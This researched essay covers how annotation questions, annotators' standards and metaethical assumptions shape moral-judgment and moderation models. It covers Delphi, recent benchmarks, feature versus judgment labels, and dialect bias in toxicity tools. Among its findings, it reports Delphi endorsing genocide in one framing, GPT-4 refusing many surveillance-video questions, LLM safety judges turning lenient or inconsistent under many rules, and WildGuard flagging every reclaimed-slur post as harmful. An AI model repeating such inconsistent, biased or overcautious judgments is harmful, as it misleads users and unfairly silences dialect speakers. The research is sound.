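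A moral realist need not accept that averaging moral judgements is a category error, but realism does not help an engineer find the correct label. Averaging removes errors only when they are independent and do not lean the same way. If each of 101 annotators independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, their majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. People who guess the number of marbles in a jar can count them to find out whether their guesses leaned one way, but nobody can check moral judgements like this. Majorities have been wrong about morality. Talat and colleagues mention past justifications of slavery and present discrimination against Roma, which has majority support in some parts of Europe.

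Relativists hold that moral claims are true only by the standards of some community. In India, many people regard eating with the left hand as unclean and offensive, so relativists would say it is wrong there and acceptable in Ohio. If they are right, a label is good evidence when the annotator belongs to the relevant community and knows its standards, and the majority label is better evidence. A crowdworker in Ohio can only guess about India. Engineers get more usable labels under relativism than under any of the other positions, but they must specify which community each label is for, and most people belong to several.

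Expressivists, such as A. J. Ayer in the 1930s, deny that moral claims describe anything. On their view, calling stealing wrong expresses disapproval of it, as booing would. Whether an annotator disapproves is still a matter of fact, and a model can predict it. But when the model itself outputs "it's wrong", it is hard to say whose disapproval is being expressed. Talat and colleagues, who do not commit themselves to expressivism, object that such a model issues judgments that no individual holds or is accountable for.

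Engineers can build the same dataset, train the same model and get the same score whether realism or one of its rivals is true. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't choose between them, which is reasonable if the goal is to predict people's answers. If they wanted people to act on the model's output because it was right, they would need to choose a position or find some other justification.

### Delphi and the step from "is" to "ought"

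David Hume questioned this step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality shift suddenly from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be, and he asked them to explain how the second could follow from the first. Labels can show that most annotators call an act wrong. Concluding that the act is wrong requires a further premise, such as that these annotators are reliable judges or that their community's standards apply. That premise may well be true, but it cannot come from the labels. Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that without it, a model's outputs are ethical only if its builders "get lucky with ethical inputs".

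The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, put Delphi online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and received a judgment. "Helping a friend" produced "It's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" produced "It's bad". Visitors have since entered more than four million queries. Jiang and colleagues had trained Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgments, most of them from a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb for everyday situations. People made fewer judgments than this, because the researchers multiplied the examples by rewording them. For instance, a program turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". Many of the situations came from the Reddit forum used for Scruples.

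Delphi predicted people's judgments well. Crowdworkers who checked its written answers to held-out examples accepted 91.2 per cent of its free-form judgments and 94.3 per cent of its answers to yes-or-no statements. It sorted acts into good, bad and "up to the individual" correctly 80.4 per cent of the time. It mostly erred by confusing good acts with those that were up to the individual. With those two categories merged, its accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Its answers also changed with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

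Delphi also made some terrible mistakes. It rated genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs" and torturing a cat acceptable "if others don't see it". It rated practising the drums acceptable at 12:15 but not at 12:30. These answers are bad predictions, not the proof critics took them for that machines cannot learn morality. Hardly any annotator would have approved of the genocide, so Delphi got a question with an agreed answer wrong. Its answer that eating with the left hand in India is normal is also a bad prediction, at least of what people in India would say. An accurate prediction of a prejudiced majority's answers would be harder to catch, because it would score well, as the St George's program did.

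Jiang and colleagues said that Delphi describes morality and does not prescribe it, because it learned that people think abandoning babies is bad, which is different from learning that it is bad. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that a system that issues moral judgments inevitably sets norms, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be. They noted that the Delphi paper called its training data a "moral textbook" and foresaw Delphi reasoning about equity and inclusion. They also argued that societies form their ethics through debate, and they described a model built on existing judgments as "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to argue back.

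In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues likened Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without endorsing those views. They said they did not endorse using Delphi to make decisions, but acknowledged the risk that people would treat it as an authority.

The comparison is sound for the data but unconvincing for the output. The survey reports what share of people in a given country hold a view, while Delphi output "It's wrong" without giving a share or a country. Critics would have had much less to object to if it had output "about 80 per cent of American crowdworkers would call this wrong". The way others presented Delphi made matters worse. AI2 (2021) described it in a newsletter as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes". GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right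 from wrong* reported that it agreed with "human ethical norms" 92.1 per cent of the time, although those norms came from a mostly American group of crowdworkers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, AI2 added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

The researchers later described Delphi in terms closer to those of their critics. The revised paper had said that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States, say that the annotators were mainly educated and white, and conclude that Delphi is not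 ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the labels 79.5 per cent of the time without being shown examples, and Delphi's developers still took this as a sign that general-purpose models have a limited moral sense. But Delphi had trained on labels from the same collection and so had learned its conventions, such as when to call an act good rather than merely optional. A person with excellent moral judgment who had not seen those labels might also score lower than Delphi on this test.

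Jiang and colleagues also applied a normative standard to Delphi. To look for bias, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement in Delphi's output as an error. The error rate was 1.3 per cent overall and 6.07 per cent for statements about socio-economic groups. Changing the wording to "should have the right" lowered the overall rate to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect a reading of the statements as descriptions of an unjust world, in which many poor people do lack such rights.

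They then collected 200,000 judgments on queries from Delphi's visitors, many about gender, race or other identities, and trained a new version that disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the original statements. This is an improvement only if people have these rights, which the researchers assumed rather than learned from their labels. The assumption seems good, and they state it openly. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in people's moral judgments and by 1971 held that theory must "work from both ends", using principles of justice to correct popular views as well as the reverse. His 1951 proposal relied on the considered judgments of people he counted as competent, a stricter test than most crowdwork applies.

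Talat and colleagues would prefer that nobody built models to judge right and wrong. They point out that a seat belt prevents injuries without any ethical reasoning, and that engineers can make other technology safer in the same direct way. This works for a car, but a forum's software has to treat some comments as acceptable and others as not, and the forum's owners can't avoid that decision by adding a safety feature.

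### Where people have to draw the line

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the hard part of content moderation is deciding what a platform allows and what it forbids, and that better software for detecting violations does not settle this. A 2016 dispute fits their view. Facebook removed a Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, then restored it after protests from the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* and others. Both sides agreed that the picture showed a naked child but disagreed about whether a rule against such pictures should cover one of the best-known images of the war.

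More data and better models can make detection easier, even in hard cases such as reclaimed slurs, but they can't settle what Facebook should do about war photographs. Even if a model predicted how users would vote on the picture, Facebook would still have to decide whether to follow users' views rather than those of historians or the woman in the photograph.

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt that questions divide neatly into facts for models to find and lines for people to draw. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain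 a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, not only when they choose what to study or how to use the results.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion, partly on the ground that public decisions differ from private ones.

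Annotators are usually in a worse position than Jeffrey's scientist, because they must choose a label and can't give a probability. A radiologist who thinks a shadow on a scan has a 30 per cent chance of being a tumour must pick "tumour" or "no tumour". One who dreads missing a cancer will pick "tumour", while one who has seen patients suffer through needless operations may not. A model trained on their labels will reproduce their caution along with their knowledge. If they could enter 30 per cent, much of the value judgment about which mistake is worse would be left to whoever acts on the number. Rudner's argument shows that a label can reflect a value judgment even when the question is factual, such as whether a tumour is present.

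### Moral reasoning in current models

Researchers now rarely train a special model to give moral verdicts, because general-purpose language models already give them fluently. Several tests from 2026 measure how well they do this, all using models that newer releases have since surpassed.

One way round the lack of agreed verdicts is to grade the reasoning. A benchmark called MoReBench does this with dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote rubrics, lists of points that a good analysis should cover. People who disagree about what someone should do may still agree that a promise or a risk to a child is relevant, so a rubric can supply a ground truth where the verdict has none. Leading models had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the rubrics' content in their answers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair, because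 the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. They asked the models for checklists too:

| Model | Rubric content covered by the model's essay | Rubric content covered by its checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

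Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' rubric items broke the benchmark's rule that items should be general. Rewriting those items raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. They conclude that language models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier studies suggested.

The results are good evidence that models can list relevant considerations, but weaker evidence of good judgment, because the small LLaMA 3.1 8B beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on checklists and trails it by 18 points on essays. A model can cover most of what any philosopher wrote down by listing many stock considerations, but to write an essay it must select and weigh them. Zhu and Lazar say that the two tasks differ and that closing the gap will require better training. They also cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even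 in scenarios with little ambiguity.

A community's standard is harder for models to learn when they could not have read about it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated settings laid out as grids, such as a café, where everyone was subject to a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. A red X appeared briefly on anyone who broke it. The model had 200 steps to work out the rule while running its own errand, and then had to complete new errands without breaking it. The rule was whatever the community punished, so the relativist's view was true by construction and every answer could be scored. The best of seven language models completed its errand without a violation in 55.3 per cent of tests. The models sometimes learned from their own punishments but made poor use of other people's. They may have been at some disadvantage, because at each step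 they received only the previous ten steps and a record of the violations they had seen.

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish what is likely to happen from what should happen, a distinction they, like many others, trace to Hume. They wrote 697 scenarios, each with two candidates who had identical qualifications and differed only in characteristics such as race, class or gender. They asked six models who was likely to be chosen and, in a separate question, who should be. A model that keeps the questions apart might predict that an employer will favour the white candidate and still recommend treating the two equally. The researchers' score is positive if a model treats the candidates equally more often when asked who should be chosen than when asked who is likely to be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55 and Claude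 Opus 4.6 averaged +0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, because it often gave the candidates equal outcomes even when asked what was likely to happen. When the researchers dropped an instruction to pick one candidate, GPT-5.5's average was close to zero.

These scores depend heavily on wording. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing a single word could move a model's average by up to 0.46 and change the ranking. When the models had to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever one came first in the prompt, which neither a prediction about employers nor a principle of fairness would justify. A model could also score well while predicting employers' choices badly, because the score measures whether its answers change with the question. Bhargava and colleagues had to decide the right answer to the "should" question. They chose equal treatment, but acknowledge that supporters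 of affirmative action might want the model to favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal.

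## How the question put to annotators changes the labels

The models that Bhargava and colleagues tested often changed their answers when asked who should be chosen instead of who was likely to be chosen. Those questions differ in meaning, but people also give different answers to questions that should logically have the same answer. If a building bans large dogs, a dog breaks the rule exactly when it is large, so a developer might expect "Is this dog large?" and "Does this dog break the rule?" to produce the same labels. Answers to the first question are feature labels, and answers to the second are judgment labels. Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in four settings and found that annotators report features more readily than violations.

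### The same items under two questions

The researchers wrote a rule for each setting. An item broke the rule if it had any one of three features:

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when annotators report features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothes at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
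| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each rule, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group marked which of the three features each item had, without seeing the rule. If an annotator marked any feature, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people in each group labelled each item, which gave 40,000 verdicts per group for each rule.

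Feature labels produced more violations under all four rules, by the margins in the table. Ignoring direction, the average gap on each item was about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Chance alone could produce a 10-point gap. If one person in five would call an item a violation, two random groups of 20 people answering the same question would differ by about 10 points on average. When direction is counted, chance differences mostly cancel out over 2,000 items, so the consistent increase in violations is better evidence that the question affects the labels.

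The researchers also tested each item separately. The groups differed significantly on 37.8 per cent of meals but on only 3.5 per cent of comments, which is within the 5 per cent that chance could produce at the usual threshold. The share for meals is high given that, on an item that divides people, the groups had to differ by about seven votes out of 20 to pass the test. It rose to 63.3 per cent among contentious meals, where at least 20 per cent of the feature labels differed from the rest.

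A skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party, so the researchers tested whether missing context explained the gap. They asked a third group about the same features but told them the purpose, for example to find clothes that "could be worn in an office or school setting". The gap persisted under all four rules. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the feature labels. These annotators still did not know that a rule existed, so the check does not show whether knowing about the rule is enough to change what people report.

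### What a model learns from each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them all against judgment labels for items held back from training. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted more violations under every rule. In comparison tests, using feature labels lowered accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For comments, switching to judgment labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model but keeping the feature labels improved it by 2.1 per cent. These two figures are rough because accuracy on comments varied a good deal between training runs.

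Any model does worse when it learns one set of answers and is scored on another, so the size and direction of the loss are more informative than its existence. A team that tested its model on more feature labels would see nothing wrong, just as the hospital software looked fine to anyone who checked only its predictions of cost. The researchers found only a few documented cases of developers using feature labels for judgments, including software that checks clothing on construction sites and software that monitors people taking tests online.

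The models were small by present standards. A stronger model would probably reproduce the feature labels more faithfully, including the surplus violations. But the comparison with lost data may not hold for a stronger model, because large models already trained on huge amounts of text can often learn a task from fewer examples.

### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has only described it badly, but someone who wrongly finds a violation may harm its owner. Rudner's argument about scientists applies here too, and a little algebra shows how it would produce the gap. Let *p* be the annotator's confidence that the dog is large, *a* the cost of a false accusation and *b* the cost of a missed violation. Finding a violation has the lower expected cost when

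(1 − p) · a < p · b, which means p > a / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the annotator should say yes whenever *p* is above 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad, *p* has to be above 0.75. An annotator who is 60 per cent sure would then mark the dog as large but say that it does not break the rule.

This is plausible, but the study did not measure how serious annotators thought a mistake would be, and one pattern in the results counts against it. The gap was smallest for clothes and comments, where the annotator judges a person, and largest for meals and dogs. The comparison is imperfect because some features are vaguer than others and the sugar in a meal is not visible in a photograph.

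Part of the gap may also come from the way the researchers constructed violations from feature labels. An annotator who reports features has three chances to say yes by mistake. If each carries a 5 per cent risk, a harmless item will be labelled a violation about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). This cannot be the whole explanation, because annotators who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. They may have left some features unmarked to stay consistent with a verdict of "no violation", although the verdicts did not change significantly when the researchers had annotators mark features first for a sample of items.

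The gap could be larger or smaller in real enforcement. The study's rules were invented, the judgments had no real consequences, and all the annotators came from one platform. The items were also deliberately borderline, and people would probably differ less over ordinary forum comments. The study does show that a developer can't assume the two questions produce the same labels.

### Asking for a view or imposing a rule

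Researchers can also let annotators use their own standard or tell them to apply someone else's. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches "descriptive" and "prescriptive". Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey and suits a researcher who wants to know what people consider hateful. In prescriptive annotation, annotators learn to apply one set of guidelines, which suits an engineer whose model has to enforce a company's policy. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets fit neither approach, because their instructions are too loose to impose one standard and they have too few annotators to show the range of opinion.

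In their experiment, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

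The group that gave personal views had 73.9 per cent agreement and a Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, of 0.20. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 67 per cent, so the group's agreement was only slightly better than chance.

The result for the group given the short definition matters most for practice. Although their question sounded official, these annotators agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. A team that uses a one-sentence definition and calls the result a policy dataset has probably collected opinions. Detailed guidelines did produce agreement, but the test was small, with 200 posts on one topic. Even long guidelines have gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment.

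The word "descriptive" has different meanings in these papers. Röttger and colleagues use it for questions that invite personal views, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues use it for questions about features, and call questions about violations "normative". If annotators check photographs for nudity against a ten-page definition, their work is prescriptive in Röttger's terms and descriptive in Balagopalan's. Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, arguing that neither requires annotators to decide whether something is a violation. That test for "normative" seems too strict, since asking annotators whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to asking them whether it breaks a rule. Bhargava and colleagues use "descriptive" for questions about what is likely to happen.

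### Language models as annotators

Developers now give much of this work to language models. An early test, described in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), found a gap in the opposite direction from Balagopalan's. The researchers gave three models frames from 928 home surveillance videos, 39 per cent of which showed a crime according to human annotators. They asked "Is there a crime happening?" and, separately, "Should the police be called?" GPT-4 answered yes to the first question 0.5 per cent of the time and to the second 20 per cent of the time, excluding its many refusals. Gemini never reported a crime but recommended calling the police for about 45 per cent of videos.

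A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still lists this result as a failure of consistency. But the two questions are not equivalent, because a resident can sensibly call the police about a stranger trying door handles before any crime is certain. Gemini also hedged on the crime question nine times out of ten, so its zero reflects caution about accusing anyone as much as a view of the video. The word "should" may also have affected the answers. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that such words lead both people and language models to see an obligation, and that in everyday situations GPT-4o rated the obligation more strongly than people did.

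A more recent study comes closer to Balagopalan's design. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 chatbot conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They asked whether each conversation broke the rules, first giving the models each rule on its own and then the whole set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules. Depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and nearly all of the shifts were towards more lenient verdicts with the full set.

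The overall verdict also conflicted with the separate ones more often as the number of rules grew, in 10–30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40–80 per cent with all 57. Accumulated errors could explain some of this increase, as with the three features. If a model wrongly finds a violation 1 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, 57 separate questions produce at least one false violation in about 44 per cent of harmless conversations. But such errors do not explain why the same rule received a more lenient verdict when it appeared alongside others. Liao and colleagues reduced the conflict rate from 71 to 38 per cent in one model by training its overall verdicts to match its separate ones. They point out that developers could equally train the separate verdicts to match the overall ones, so someone still has to decide which to trust.

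Models can also give different labels when the question stays the same and only its presentation changes. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed and varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it answered both questions together, and whether it also stated its confidence. Repeated runs of one set-up agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, but agreement between different set-ups of the same model was lower, at 0.76. The estimated share of hate speech in the same tweets ranged from 14.5 to 53 per cent, depending on the model and set-up.

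Tests on people do not reliably predict how the question changes models' labels. Reiter and colleagues compared their models' labels with earlier human labels for the same tweets. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by 6 percentage points but raised the models' rate by nearly 3. In comparable set-ups, the models' estimates varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as people's.

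Rewording matters more for some models than for others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging a prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 points compared with other versions of the same meaning, while swapping in synonyms made little difference. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked models to decide whether AI agents had broken a safety policy. Rewrites that human reviewers had certified as equivalent reversed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the reversals that occurred when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Deliberately loosening the policy reversed 32 to 71 per cent, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the models were responding to its content. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra reversals under the equivalent rewrites, which suggests that better models may not have this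 weakness.

Models can also apply rules with some understanding of their purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave people and models cases such as a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent noise. A quiet guide dog breaks the rule's wording but respects its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse. Both wording and purpose influenced the verdicts of people and models, including on new cases written after the models' training data ended. These effects persisted despite changes to the instructions and the answer scale. But the models' answers varied less than people's, so repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a survey of opinion.

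These experiments show that a language model's labels depend on how people ask the question, although none repeats Balagopalan's comparison exactly, with one group of models reporting a rule's features and another judging violations of it. The results do not support a general claim that models are harsher or more lenient than people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), for example, human annotators judged that 59 per cent of a sample of answers fitted a documented cultural norm, while two language models approved about 49 per cent.

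### Matching the question to the use

A forum that wants to know what its members find offensive should ask many of them for their personal view of each comment, without defining "offensive", and keep every answer. If it wants a search tool that finds comments containing threats, it should define a threat and ask annotators whether each comment contains one. Those labels are suitable for searching, but the forum should not treat every match as a violation.

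To remove comments automatically, the forum should show annotators the full rule with worked examples, tell them that a violation means removal, and ask whether the comment breaks the rule. Annotators can then record the clause they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends, so that the forum can trace a disputed label to the wording behind it. Judgment labels take longer to collect, and a forum that can pay for only a few thousand should use some to test its model and the rest to adjust a model trained on cheaper feature labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest both uses.

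The forum should also test its criteria before it pays for a full set of labels. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Black-Box Labels* with nine yes-or-no questions meant to sort sales claims into three categories. A few questions caused most of the unstable answers. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, and more labelling would not have removed that overlap.

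Leniency in close cases is not always desirable. A school kitchen that screens meals for nuts would rather throw away a safe meal than serve a dangerous one, so it should ask whether nuts might be present and act on any reasonable suspicion. It should write that choice into the instructions, since a team that gets strict labels only because it happened to ask about features may not notice it has made one.

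If a language model supplies the labels, Reiter and colleagues advise comparing at least two reasonable set-ups on the same items before trusting an estimate. The team should also check the model against people's judgment labels, and keep the model and prompt fixed when comparing periods. Otherwise, if a forum starts sending tweets to the model in batches of six halfway through the year, it could report a change in hate speech that came entirely from the batching.

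## How annotators' own standards enter models

Labels depend on who the annotators are, even when a forum asks them exactly the question it needs answered. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans and some other people use. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective API, a free Google tool that scores comments for toxicity. The tool scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday", an equally harmless way to say the same thing in African American English, at 95 per cent.

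### From recruitment to removal

Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so researchers who want examples usually search for them. Researchers built two widely used collections, of about 25,000 and about 100,000 tweets, at least partly by searching for words from Hatebase, an online list of hate terms, and then paid crowdworkers to label the results. These searches also return friendly uses of reclaimed words.

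Sap and colleagues estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The search could have found ruder tweets in one dialect than in another, so these correlations do not prove that the annotators misjudged anything.

To see how much depended on the annotators, the researchers had new ones label 1,351 of the tweets, with five answers per tweet. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the likely dialect, and the instructions asked a third to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, these were the shares of "yes" answers:

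| What annotators had | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Each group saw the same tweets, so the original labels partly reflected missing information, as labels on reclaimed slurs do. (The effect of dialect on "offends me" answers was small enough to be chance.) Sap and colleagues also suggest that the annotators, three-quarters of whom were white, may have avoided answers that would make them look prejudiced because they were thinking about race.

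The researchers also trained a model on each collection. On test tweets from the smaller one, the model was more accurate for African American English (94.3 per cent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 per cent), so comparing accuracy by dialect would not have revealed a problem. But annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets "offensive", and a model can score well on those tweets by predicting that label nearly every time. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the model flagged 46.3 per cent of those in African American English and 9.0 per cent of the white-aligned ones. This comparison still treats the labels as correct, so it may understate the gap.

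The model trained on the larger collection also failed to flag 30.5 per cent of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2 per cent of such tweets in African American English.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple model on each of five datasets with very different annotators. They ran all five models on tweets by people whose vocabulary resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white areas:

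| Who labelled the training data | Label predicted | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowdworkers, larger collection | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| The dataset's own researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Researchers using guidelines inspired by critical race theory | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
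| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The gap appeared even when the annotators were anti-racism activists. The largest ratio came from a dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped build. Word choice explains part of the gap. One reclaimed slur occurred in about 2.25 per cent of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15 per cent of the white-aligned ones. When the researchers compared only tweets that shared a keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

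Posts disappear only when a platform acts on the scores, for example by removing everything above a threshold. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested an open toxicity model that, on average, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. A single threshold then removes more posts by speakers of the dialect, and Ghimire considers this seemingly neutral rule a greater concern than the biased score. Davidson and colleagues predicted the same harm from their models' output but did not count posts that a platform had removed.

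### What annotators believe

Annotators' beliefs matter as well as their knowledge. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The annotators also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, which had these correlations with how offensive they found the anti-Black posts:

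| Attitude | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |

Annotators' racist beliefs account for about 26 per cent of the variance in their average ratings. Race made less difference, with Black annotators rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white annotators 3.59.

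Part of the strongest correlation may come from measuring one opinion twice. The scale for racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts was "Where is white history month?" People who think Black Americans get unfair advantages would score high on the scale and also see little wrong with that post.

The links were much weaker for posts in African American English. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating these posts as racist, and not significantly with rating them as offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated them either, so recruiting more Black annotators might not be enough to correct labels on dialect.

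In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. People with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive. This time conservatives also rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but these posts could contain swear words and reclaimed slurs, which the first study had excluded.

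The researchers then checked whether Perspective's scores resembled some annotators' ratings more than others'. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. This is weak evidence that the tool's scores reflected racist attitudes, because the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), both correlations are low, and the researchers called the comparison a pilot.

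In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They criticise Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built the tool, for not documenting who its annotators were, which left outsiders unable to trace the tool's judgments back to them. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

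### Newer systems and other languages

Language models are taking over Perspective's work. They can take more context into account, but the models researchers have tested still do badly on reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the author belonged to that community. Cohen's kappa between the models and the majority of these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur reclaimed by Black communities, it was below zero for nearly every model, meaning agreement was lower than expected by chance.

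Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and an OpenAI moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of the two uses to the prompt. Another model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

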